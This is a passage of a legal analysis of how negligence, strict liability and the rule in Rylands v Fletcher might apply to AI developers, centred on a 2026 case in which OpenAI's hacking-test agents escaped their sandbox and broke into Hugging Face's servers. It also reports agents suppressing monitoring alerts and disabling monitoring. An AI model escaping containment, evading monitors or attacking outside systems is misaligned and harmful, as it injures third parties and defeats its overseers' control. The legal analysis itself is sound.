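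He also describes a stronger version, in which the developer must prove that it was not negligent. The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced:

| Rule | What the claimant shows about fault | If the developer offers no evidence of care | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Specific carelessness | The jury decides whether the claimant's evidence is enough | The developer wins |
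| *Res ipsa loquitur* in California | The three conditions | The jury must find negligence | The developer wins |
| Malfunction doctrine | A clear malfunction | The jury may find negligence | The developer wins |
| Stronger malfunction doctrine | A clear malfunction | The jury must find negligence | The claimant wins |

An agent that breaks into a stranger's server fits both definitions. A person who did the same would commit a crime, and the server's owner reasonably expects other companies' experiments to stay off its machines. OpenAI had not asked its models to attack Hugging Face, though it could answer that it had asked them to hack and had made them more willing to do so.

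The doctrine is less convincing about what the break-in proves. Ramakrishnan reasons that an egregious malfunction suggests either that the developer skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or that it released the model despite knowing of the danger. Both inferences are weaker when the malfunction occurs during a capability test, because the developer may be running the test to find out whether the model is dangerous. An attack on a dummy server inside the sandbox gives the developer useful information, whereas the same attack on a real company suggests that the containment was poor. A court applying the doctrine to unreleased models would therefore do better to treat the escape as the malfunction and let the developer explain how it had tried to prevent it.

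Ramakrishnan raises the objection that claimants who can win without investigating the developer have less reason to expose its internal decisions. He answers that it would be unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He adds that claimants would still have a financial reason to investigate, since proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. He cites the complaint filed by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The complaint already contains detailed allegations that OpenAI cut short its safety testing.

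### Several laboratories and stolen copies

A victim who cannot say whose model did the damage gets no help from rules about inferring carelessness. Suppose three developers were testing hacking agents in the week of an attack, and the surviving records are consistent with any of the three agents having carried it out. Under *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, each developer would have to prove that its agent did not cause the harm only if all three developers had been careless towards the victim. If two had contained their agents properly, the case would be closer to *Garcia v. Joseph Vince* (1978), in which a fencer injured by a sabre could not tell which of two suppliers had provided it. A California appeal court refused to shift the burden of proof to the suppliers because only one of them could have been at fault.

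Market-share liability is even less promising. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not identify, decades later, which company had made it. The California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each paying in proportion to its market share. Unreleased models have no market shares. And while the DES manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, one developer's model and sandbox may be far more dangerous than another's.

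A stolen copy creates a different problem, because the developer has no record of what the thief does with it. The victim would have to prove that the attacker used this model and that the attack would have failed without it. If the attacker could have done equally well with a model anyone can download, the developer's poor security may not have caused the loss.

Courts have more ways to help a victim who knows which developer was involved. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. The California Supreme Court made the motel's owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that carelessly failed to monitor its AI agents has likewise deprived the victim of the best evidence of what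 happened.

Weil, who defends strict liability, argues that negligence claims will often fail on causation because the models are opaque. A claimant may prove that a developer tested too little, but not that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital's negligence led her to take an overdose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

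Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when they have seen strong evidence of fault. He speculates that some judges might dismiss more claims for lack of proof under strict liability, where fault is officially irrelevant. The problem is modest for Hugging Face, because keeping the agents off the internet would clearly have prevented the attack.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

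Most of the useful evidence about the July attack exists because OpenAI investigated it and published its findings. The Associated Press reports that the state's complaint also cites two later publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

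The company's own statements may also count against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. OpenAI meant this as a lesson for everyone, but a claimant could quote it as a description of OpenAI's own safeguards. The rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, but it does not normally exclude a company's own statements when they are used against it.

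These disclosures support Ramakrishnan's concern that developers have a reason not to look for dangers, because looking creates evidence against them. Drug and car makers have the same incentive, but regulators can force them to test and report. American AI developers face much less of that pressure, and society relies heavily on them to discover what their models can do.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues, more hopefully, that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure by helping the developer prove it was careful. The paper cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. One author worked at Hugging Face, though the paper predates the attack. The nuclear comparison is informative about companies that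 must keep records anyway and have mostly good things to record, but a developer deciding whether to open an investigation that may reveal harm to strangers is in a different position.

Supporters of strict liability reply that a developer loses less by producing evidence of its carelessness if it must pay whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan answers that proof of fault would still increase awards, and that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because causation is then most of what the victim has to prove.

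Suppose an agent has done $10 million of recoverable damage, and the victim has a 10% chance of tracing it without the developer's help. If the developer investigates and tells the victim, tracing becomes certain. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance a jury would find the developer negligent.

| | Expected payment if the developer stays silent | Expected payment if it tells the victim | Cost of telling |
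|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0.5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| Strict liability | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |

Telling the victim costs a developer twice as much under strict liability as under negligence. This comparison leaves out reputation and any penalty for concealment, and it assumes that silence does not make a finding of negligence more likely. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a jury may also hold it against a developer that it chose the less traceable way of operating without good reason.

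The events of 2026 cannot show how strong this deterrent is. OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack and called in law enforcement, so staying silent was unusually risky. OpenAI also kept publishing after the states began to threaten action, perhaps because it expected concealment to look worse. The record is also incomplete, because nobody can observe the incidents that developers chose not to investigate.

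The disclosures also don't answer every question a claimant would ask. OpenAI chose what to put in its 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the earlier run continue. The state complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of the danger unknown.

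### Making it safer to report, or more expensive not to

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it harms someone and either failed to disclose the incident or failed to take reasonable steps to discover it. They could impose similar penalties on developers that do not employ independent investigators. Such penalties would have to be large, because they apply only when a victim finds the developer anyway. In the strict-liability example, telling the victim would become the cheaper choice only if the developer faced more than $100 million in liability when caught. He doubts that any such reform would fully counteract the incentive, so he also calls for regulation before harm occurs.

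Protected reporting would reduce what a developer loses by disclosing information. For decades, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally may not use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants may use its factual findings.

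California judges could not create a similar protection for AI developers. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an appeal court refused to recognise a privilege for companies' critical reviews of their own conduct, because only the legislature can add privileges to the state's Evidence Code. A statute could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong while leaving its logs, alerts and staff messages open to discovery. If the statute protected those records too, a victim like Hugging Face might learn who had attacked it but still be unable to prove carelessness.

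Employees are another source of evidence. The 15 states also asked OpenAI to ensure that nobody suffers retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct. An engineer who saw the June alert could tell a regulator about it even if the company decided not to investigate.

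## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A claimant relying on strict liability needs much less evidence from inside the company, but must persuade a judge that the defendant's activity was abnormally dangerous, meaning that it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when done with care. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that a jury does not decide whether an activity qualifies, because that is a question of law.

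### The two American tests

The doctrine grew out of the English rule in Rylands v Fletcher, and most American courts now apply it through section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977). The judge considers six factors:

1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
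4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the place is inappropriate for it;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A claimant does not need to establish all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Henson (2024) notes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that most courts first ask whether reasonable care would have dealt with the risk. If so, they usually leave the claimant to sue in negligence.

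Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) (2010) replaces the six factors with two conditions, and the claimant must prove both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A risk can be highly significant because an accident is likely, or because an unlikely accident would be disastrous. "Everyone involved" includes the victim and third parties, so OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's users did not take reasonable care when they left login credentials exposed.

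Unlike section 520, the newer section 20 does not treat an activity's location and value as separate factors, which helps a claimant who sues over a useful activity. But section 20 excludes any activity in common usage, however dangerous, whereas under section 520 other factors could outweigh common usage.

### Blasting, poison gas and a leaking tank car

In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. The owner did not try to prove the contractors had been careless. New York's courts had long imposed strict liability when blasting threw debris onto a neighbour's land, but not when only the shock wave did the damage. The state's highest court abandoned that distinction. It accepted that blasting was lawful and often necessary, but said the issue was who should bear the cost of the damage.

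California's leading case is *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948). A pest controller released hydrogen cyanide in a basement to kill cockroaches, and the gas spread to a pharmacy in the same building, where it poisoned an employee. The California Supreme Court held the pest controller strictly liable for an "ultrahazardous" activity. Fumigators used the gas routinely, but the court reasoned that they were few and did specialised work, so the activity was not in common usage. By the same reasoning, a practice could be routine at every large AI developer and still not be in common usage.

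In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner, applying Illinois law, refused to impose strict liability for a chemical leak. American Cyanamid had shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail tank car that leaked in a yard near Chicago. The company that ran the yard sued for the roughly $981,000 it had spent on decontamination. Posner reasoned that the chemical escaped because somebody failed to maintain or check the car properly, not because it corroded the tank, and that negligence law could deal with that failure.

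Posner also said that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. A claimant therefore has to show that what the developer did with an AI model was dangerous even when done carefully, not merely that the model is dangerous.

Courts have also applied strict liability to companies testing technology they developed themselves. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors* (1962), the New Jersey Supreme Court imposed it on a company whose rocket-engine tests had damaged nearby homes. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), landowners blamed ground vibrations from a rocket-motor test for damage to their water supply, and a California appeals court treated the test as ultrahazardous. A developer can therefore be strictly liable for harm caused by testing a dangerous machine on its own premises, even if it has never sold one.

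### A hacking test under the six factors

A developer might remove an agent's safeguards and give it a series of hacking exercises to measure its maximum hacking ability, as OpenAI did in July.

The harm from such a test could be great, since an agent that can take over a server at Hugging Face might also reach one at a hospital or a power company. The probability of such harm is harder to judge. OpenAI has lost control of its agents many times, according to California, but few of the known incidents seem to have damaged anything physical. A claimant might still satisfy the factors on risk, because under a comment to section 520 a comparatively slight chance can be enough if the possible harm is as serious as a nuclear explosion. The claimant would need evidence that a disaster was a realistic possibility.

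Reasonable care is the most difficult factor for Hugging Face. Its negligence claim depends on arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the run or cutting the agents off from the internet. If that is right, the attack resembles the leak from the tank car, and negligence is the proper claim. Hugging Face could plead negligence and strict liability in the alternative, but evidence that strengthens one claim would tend to weaken the other.

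OpenAI would probably defend a negligence claim by arguing that nobody knew about the flaw and that no sandbox is perfect. Both arguments would weaken its defence to strict liability, because they support the view that care cannot make the activity safe. Under section 520, it is enough that a serious risk remains after the developer has taken all reasonable precautions, even if some conceivable precaution could remove it.

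How much risk remains is a factual question on which experts are likely to disagree. In the earlier illustration, better isolation reduced the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.1%. A judge might call a 0.1% chance of a loss that large highly significant, especially if the developer runs many such tests. But if the developer can test the agent on a machine that isn't connected to any network, the remaining risk may be close to zero.

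An activity's location used to mean its physical surroundings. Blasting that may be unobjectionable in a desert is abnormally dangerous in a city. For a hacking agent, the obvious equivalent is the network, because a machine with a route to the internet is close to every other connected computer, wherever the building is. Henson would remove location as a factor for AI, but a judge could easily adapt it.

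A developer would probably rely most on the value of its tests, which may reveal that a model is too dangerous to release. However, a useful activity can still be abnormally dangerous, and the contractors in *Spano* were held liable even though the tunnel they were building was useful. According to Henson, the Restatement's provision on an activity's value was meant mainly for communities that depend on the activity, such as a town built around one industry. Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI's tests.

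Taken together, the factors favour strict liability only if the judge accepts that a careful developer cannot reliably contain the agent. The July attack is poor evidence of that, because OpenAI missed many chances to prevent it. An escape from a test that independent experts had reviewed and considered well isolated would be much better evidence.

### How the description changes the answer

Neither Restatement specifies how broadly a judge must describe the activity, so the parties would devote much of their argument to the description. The table applies the two conditions of section 20 to four descriptions of the same developer's work.

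| Activity | Highly significant risk despite reasonable care? | Outside common usage? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | No, because most AI models can do little physical harm | No |
| Training a frontier model | Disputed among experts | Yes, because few companies can afford it |
| Testing a hacking agent without safeguards on an isolated machine | Probably not | Yes |
| Testing the same agent on a machine with a route to the internet | Probably | Yes |

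The final description suits the claimant best, but the developer could object that it includes the mistake the claimant alleges. If a careful developer would have removed the route to the internet, the claim is really one of negligence. The objection fails if the test must use the internet to be informative, for example because the developer wants to see how the agent behaves on live websites. The route is then part of the activity, just as the location is part of the activity when someone blasts in a city.

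Defining the activity as "training a frontier model" would cover the whole business of a few companies, including much work that endangers nobody, and would require the judge to take a position on predictions that experts dispute. For models that pass through several companies, Weil suggests in Filan's interview that a court should ask separately whether each company's step, such as training, fine-tuning or deployment, was abnormally dangerous, and apply negligence to any step that was not. A court could take the same narrower approach to the steps of a single developer's work.

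Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw such lines in a principled way. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can only find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can only find flaws in simple code. They differ in how much risk they pose and how good a reason the developer needs to release them. He thinks negligence law considers those factors more openly.

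His objection is persuasive against a rule for "dangerous capabilities" in general, but less so against a rule for tests without safeguards, because a developer's records will show whether it turned the safeguards off. A court would still need to decide how capable an agent must be for the rule to apply, but judges have made similar distinctions between explosives and fireworks, or between a reservoir and a garden pond.

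### Whether internal use is in common usage

A public release makes it harder to argue that an AI model is not in common usage. Under a comment to section 20, electricity supply is in common usage even if only one company runs the wires, because the wires reach most people's homes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position. The public has no such connection to a model that its developer uses only in-house, and people outside the company bear some of the risk without having accepted the technology into their lives.

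Henson argues that even widespread use would not prove acceptance, because people cannot consent to a risk they do not know they are running. She cites a Pew survey in which only 30% of Americans recognised all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. Her argument is stronger for a secret test than for a chatbot that people choose to open.

Internal use also removes an obstacle that Ramakrishnan identifies for claims over released models, because a developer that runs its own agent is a user rather than a seller. Courts have generally refused to impose this form of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, the Oregon Supreme Court refused to impose it on a gun manufacturer because the danger came from misuse of the gun.

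But "internal use" includes much more than hacking tests. If thousands of companies have agents write their software, a developer that does the same with an unreleased model is doing something ordinary, even if the model is unusually capable. Security firms also routinely attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and a developer could describe its hacking test as the same kind of work.

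The answer may also change over time. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, and he cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that openly available Chinese models would match Anthropic's newest hacking model within a year and a half. Once anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, tests like OpenAI's could become common among security companies. Section 20 would then no longer apply, even though the danger had not fallen. This weakness in the common-usage condition explains why Henson would abolish it for AI.

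### Which harms are covered

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the farmer's strict liability claim because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying debris and shock waves, not its effect on nervous animals.

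An agent that breaks into an outside computer during a hacking test causes the kind of harm that makes the test dangerous. If the agent instead published a false accusation against someone, the victim would need a different claim.

Section 20 also requires physical harm, and section 519 of the older Restatement covers harm to people, land and belongings. Henson would likewise exclude claims for economic loss alone. If an agent burns out a company's servers, the company clearly meets this requirement. If the agent wipes the disks, the company faces the same conflicting authorities on altered data as in negligence. If the agent only copies files, the company probably does not meet the requirement. For Hugging Face, whose losses were mostly stolen data and staff time, this limit may matter more than any dispute over how dangerous the test was.

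A laboratory accident fits the doctrine far better. If an unreleased model designs an experiment that releases a dangerous pathogen and the neighbours fall ill, they have suffered the kind of physical harm the doctrine covers. Working with the pathogen would be the abnormally dangerous activity, so the neighbours would not have to prove anything about the model.

The doctrine might also apply to stolen model weights. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, even though the thieves had acted deliberately. Someone harmed by a stolen model could argue that storing its weights is similarly dangerous. But the explosives damaged buildings near the store, whereas the weights do no harm until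 the thief runs the model somewhere else. A court might therefore see the case as closer to *Bridges*, where the owners of a stolen gun were not liable.

Under section 24 of the newer Restatement, strict liability does not apply to someone who carries on the activity because the law requires it. This exception could become important if governments begin to regulate tests. A developer could use it as a defence for a dangerous test it had to run to satisfy a regulator, but not for one it chose to run. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in litigation over radioactive releases from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, because the contractors had not been legally obliged to operate the plant.

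### The case for extending strict liability

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. The tiger's owner must pay for a bite even if the cage was sound, and Weil thinks courts should apply the same rule to the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands. The developer would be liable for foreseeable harms that result from the activity's inherent danger.

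Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts look too narrowly at what the defendant did. If Weil hit someone with his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Economists call how much of an activity someone does, and in what form, the activity level. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained or deployed a model at all.

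Weil also thinks that current precautions are too weak to serve as a legal standard. In a letter to California lawmakers about an earlier AI bill, Anthropic described AI safety as a new field in which best practices were still a matter of original research, yet it wanted a developer's liability to depend partly on whether the developer had followed them. Weil replies that following them may not be enough, and that the responsible choice may be to wait until they improve. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to wait without requiring the government to know in advance which precautions would work.

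Henson bases a similar conclusion on the unpredictability of AI. She would replace the factors of common usage and place with a new one, the inability to foresee an activity's harms even with reasonable care. If that factor were met, a court could find the activity abnormally dangerous without considering the others. She compares AI to the early nuclear industry, whose risks Congress described in 1946 as unknown.

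Her detailed example is less convincing. A widely used hospital algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. It passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected, because less money had been spent on their care. Researchers and the manufacturer reduced the bias by 84% by changing what the algorithm predicted. This suggests that careful design could have removed most of the risk, which is a reason to apply negligence.

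Henson's new factor would also conflict with section 20, which requires a foreseeable risk. The factor would add little to a claim over a hacking test, since a developer that removes an agent's safeguards can foresee that the agent may hack. It would matter more in a case like the earlier example of a bookkeeping model that designs a poison, but making the developer pay is harder to justify there because no one could have suspected the danger.

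### Whether the run should have happened

Ramakrishnan argues that going ahead with an activity can itself be negligent, as with the drug in *Lance v. Wyeth*. He accepts that, in the standard example, few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer route to the shops because it is prettier, since society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. But no similar custom permits a company to release a dangerous AI model, and jury instructions are broad and do not separate activity levels from care. He also cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside the ground. Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

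This answer works better for a single reckless test than for the number of tests. A developer may repeat an evaluation hundreds of times, with small changes, and take proper care each time. A claimant would find it very hard to prove that the three-hundredth run was one too many, although each run adds to the total risk.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a properly isolated run is worth $30,000 to the developer but still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 million loss, so the expected harm is $50,000. Suppose also that the developer could pay for the loss in full, and that a court applying negligence would examine only the developer's precautions.

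| | Outsiders gain nothing from the run | Outsiders gain $40,000 from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Expected harm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Is the run worthwhile for society? | No | Yes |
| What a careful developer does under negligence | Runs it | Runs it |
| What the developer does under strict liability | Cancels it | Cancels it |

Under negligence, a careful developer ignores the expected harm because it will not have to pay for it. Strict liability would make the developer pay, but the developer would ignore the $40,000 gain to outsiders because it does not receive that benefit. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on how much outsiders gain from the developer's activity.

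### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Ramakrishnan bases his main objection on that gain, arguing that a strictly liable developer bears all the costs of its activity but receives only some of the benefits. A general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it. He gives the example of a chatbot that helps doctors with difficult diagnoses. If the developer must pay whenever a sensible suggestion turns out to be wrong, it may make the chatbot say less, and more patients may go undiagnosed. He also points to vaccines, which some manufacturers probably stopped making because of the cost of lawsuits.

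Supporters of strict liability, including Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, reply that the government can subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. In the example, a grant of a little over $20,000 would persuade the developer to do the useful run. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy for AI companies would not help, because a developer would still gain by blocking any request that might lead to a lawsuit. The subsidy would have to reward the developer for answering that particular kind of request. No government is likely to design such a scheme soon, and running one would take great expertise.

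Most of this argument concerns models that outsiders use. If a developer keeps a model in-house, strict liability for its experiments doesn't deprive any doctor of help with a diagnosis. The subsidy problem is also simpler for in-house models, because a public body could pay for a particular safety test and require the developer to publish the results, without having to decide how a chatbot should answer millions of different questions.

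The objection is weakest when the developer uses an unreleased model to make money directly, for example by trading on financial markets. The company then receives nearly all the benefit, so there is little reason to let it pass the cost of accidents to strangers. But such trading would rarely meet the doctrine's other conditions, because the losses would be financial.

Strict liability is harder to justify for safety tests. If a test reveals that a model can break into hospitals, the hospitals benefit even though they pay nothing for the information. A developer that faced strict liability for testing but only negligence for release might test less and release the model anyway. It would be liable in negligence for that choice only if a victim could prove that the missing test led to the injury. A legislature that wanted strict liability for dangerous tests would therefore also have to consider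 liability for skipping them.

Some tests benefit outsiders more than others. A developer that publishes its methods and warns the affected software companies gives outsiders far more than one that keeps the results for its next product. Judges applying section 520 could consider this difference under the factor on value to the community. Section 20 gives them no obvious way to do so, which makes it the less attractive standard for this purpose.

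### One rule for AI, or several

Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* argues that courts should apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures to different uses of AI and different types of harm, rather than make a general choice between negligence and strict liability. They acknowledge that this runs against the history of tort law, which has moved over centuries from many separate rules towards a uniform standard of care. They consider the choice between uniform and varied rules a more serious problem than the opacity of AI models, because courts can often judge a defendant's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its output.

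Deciding activity by activity whether strict liability applies suits unreleased models, because their risks vary so much with what the developer is doing. A court could hold a developer strictly liable for physical damage caused by a hacking agent without safeguards, and apply negligence to the same company's coding assistants. But a developer might not know which rule governs a new activity until somebody sues.

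Insurance is another reason for a narrow rule. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability across a whole enterprise would increase duplicated insurance cover. Victims who already insure themselves against a loss would also bear part of the developer's premium, which could cost them more than they gained in safety. The warning applies mainly to customers, who pay the developer's costs through higher prices. A hospital with no connection to the developer does not pay those prices, and a rule limited to a few dangerous tests would not add much to the total cost of insurance.

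### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided whether training, testing or releasing an AI model is abnormally dangerous. Weil himself says negligence is the only route to liability that current law clearly offers.

The California Attorney General's case against OpenAI does not rely on this doctrine, so a private claimant would probably have to raise it. The Hugging Face incident is the best known, but the company's losses are mostly not the kind the doctrine covers. A stronger first case would probably come from someone whose equipment an escaped agent had destroyed, or from a patient it had injured. The developer could ask the judge to dismiss the strict liability claim before discovery. The judge might then have to decide how dangerous the test was from the complaint alone. An unsure judge could let the claim proceed and decide after hearing the experts.

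## The rule in Rylands v Fletcher

English law has no general strict liability for dangerous activities, but it still has the older, narrower rule from which the American doctrine grew. That rule covers dangerous things that someone keeps on land and that escape from it. It may not cover an AI agent that gets out of its sandbox, because judges developed it for water, chemicals and explosives, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so from the machines on which OpenAI was running them.

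### The flooded mine

In 1860 John Rylands arranged for a reservoir to be built to supply his cotton mill. Old mine shafts beneath it, badly filled in, connected with Thomas Fletcher's colliery. When the reservoir filled, one of the shafts burst and water flooded the mine. Rylands had not been careless, but Mr Justice Blackburn held him liable anyway. Under Blackburn's rule, anyone who brings something onto land for their own purposes and keeps it there must pay for the natural consequences of its escape, if it was likely to do harm by escaping. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cairns added that the rule applied only to a "non-natural" use of land.

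A claimant must prove that the defendant brought a dangerous thing onto land and kept it there, that this was a non-natural use of the land, that the thing escaped, and that the escape caused damage. The defendant can avoid liability by showing that the real cause was the claimant's own act, a third party's act or an act of God, such as an extraordinary storm.

The timing of the case may have helped Fletcher. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), judges were well aware of the harm a burst reservoir could do because the Dale Dyke dam had burst in 1864 and killed 238 people.

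### How later judges narrowed it

In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured a government inspector working there. She did not allege negligence. The House of Lords rejected her claim because she was injured inside the factory, and the rule requires the danger to escape from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside its occupation or control.

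*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) concerned a tannery whose solvent had dripped onto the floor for years, seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. The House of Lords held that a defendant is liable only for a kind of damage it could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody at the tannery could have foreseen damage of this kind. The defendant does not need to have foreseen how the escape would happen.

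In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a leaking water pipe to a block of flats washed away an embankment that supported a gas main. The House of Lords rejected the gas company's claim because an ordinary pipe creates no exceptional danger. Lord Bingham also required the use of the land to be extraordinary and unusual for its time and place. He and Lord Hoffmann said the rule does not cover personal injury, because they regarded it as a branch of private nuisance, which protects interests in land. Lord Hoffmann suggested another guide to non-natural use, which the case digest *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works* summarises as whether the damage was insurable. Many companies buy insurance against computer intrusions, so that guide would weigh against their claims.

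In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire spread from a tyre-fitting business that kept about 3,000 tyres and damaged the premises next door. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim partly because the tyres themselves had not escaped. It added that the tyres were not exceptionally dangerous, and that storing them was normal on a light industrial estate.

### A petrol leak in the Bahamas

The rule seemed nearly obsolete until March 2026, when the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, revived it in *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* (2026). About 24,000 gallons of petrol had leaked from a filling station in Nassau. Lillian Russell, who owned a house across the road, said it had contaminated her land. Rubis, which had leased the station to another company, replied that filling stations are an ordinary sight in Nassau.

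Lord Leggatt rejected that defence. He held that a use is non-natural if it is a specialised activity, rather than one that a large proportion of people carry on, and is exceptionally dangerous if something escapes. Neighbours can be expected to put up with the risks of ordinary plumbing because they impose the same risks on each other. Russell kept no petrol tanks, so she had no reason to bear the risks of Rubis's tanks. The Privy Council sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the petrol had reached her land.

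Lord Leggatt also doubted that the rule excludes personal injury, although he did not have to decide the point. He discussed the Aberfan disaster of 1966, in which a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a Welsh village and killed 144 people, most of them children. If the rule protected only land, the mine's operator would have been strictly liable for the damage to the school building but not for the deaths. According to New Law Journal's *Has Rylands v Fletcher come back from the dead?* (2026), the barrister Richard Buckley thinks the judgment could weaken the rule's link to private nuisance.

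Privy Council decisions carry great weight in England but do not normally bind English judges, so a developer sued there could still rely on Lord Bingham's stricter test and on *Stannard*.

### Where the rule would help a claimant

If Hugging Face and OpenAI were both English companies and the July test had taken place in an English data centre, Hugging Face would be better off on several points than under the American doctrine.

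English and American law differ most in how they treat precautions. In the United States, Hugging Face would weaken its strict liability claim by proving that OpenAI could easily have prevented the attack. In England that proof would not weaken the claim, because a thing is dangerous under the rule if it creates an exceptional risk once it has escaped, even if the escape was unlikely and easy to prevent. OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to the unknown flaw in the package software either, because Rylands was liable even though he had not known about the faulty shafts.

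The usefulness of the developer's test would not matter either. The Privy Council held that a benefit to the community does not justify leaving the person hurt by an escape to bear the loss. This is harsh on a developer that tests a model to protect the public, but it means the judge does not have to estimate the value of the test.

Testing a hacking agent without its safeguards is also plainly specialised. It would remain so even if every large security company did it, because most people and businesses would not. Under the American doctrine, by contrast, a developer may eventually be able to argue that such tests are in common usage. On Lord Bingham's test, a developer might argue that running powerful models is an ordinary use of a data centre, much as keeping tyres was for the tyre business.

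It also would not matter that the developer rented the building or the servers. Rylands built his reservoir on land belonging to Lord Wilton, and Lord Leggatt confirmed that liability falls on whoever brings the dangerous thing onto the land and keeps it there on their own account. A landlord who merely gives permission is not liable, which would probably protect a cloud company that rents out machines and leaves the customer to decide what to run. Rubis had done much more than give permission. It required its tenant to sell only Rubis petrol, supplied the tanks and kept control of their repair. A cloud company that helped design and run a dangerous test could be in a similar position.

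### Whether a signal is a dangerous thing

Hugging Face's claim is much weaker on the question of what escaped. Lord Leggatt described the rule as protecting people from physical damage caused by "a tangible thing which escapes from land". That description is unhelpful to Hugging Face, whose evidence is a log of commands. It is not a ruling on software, though, because he was contrasting the rule with private nuisance and had no reason to think about software.

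Some authority supports applying the rule to things that are neither solid nor liquid. In *Eastern and South African Telegraph v Cape Town Tramways* (1902), current from an electric tramway disturbed messages on a submarine cable. The Privy Council accepted that electricity could fall within the rule, but rejected the claim because the current had done no ordinary damage and had only interfered with unusually sensitive equipment.

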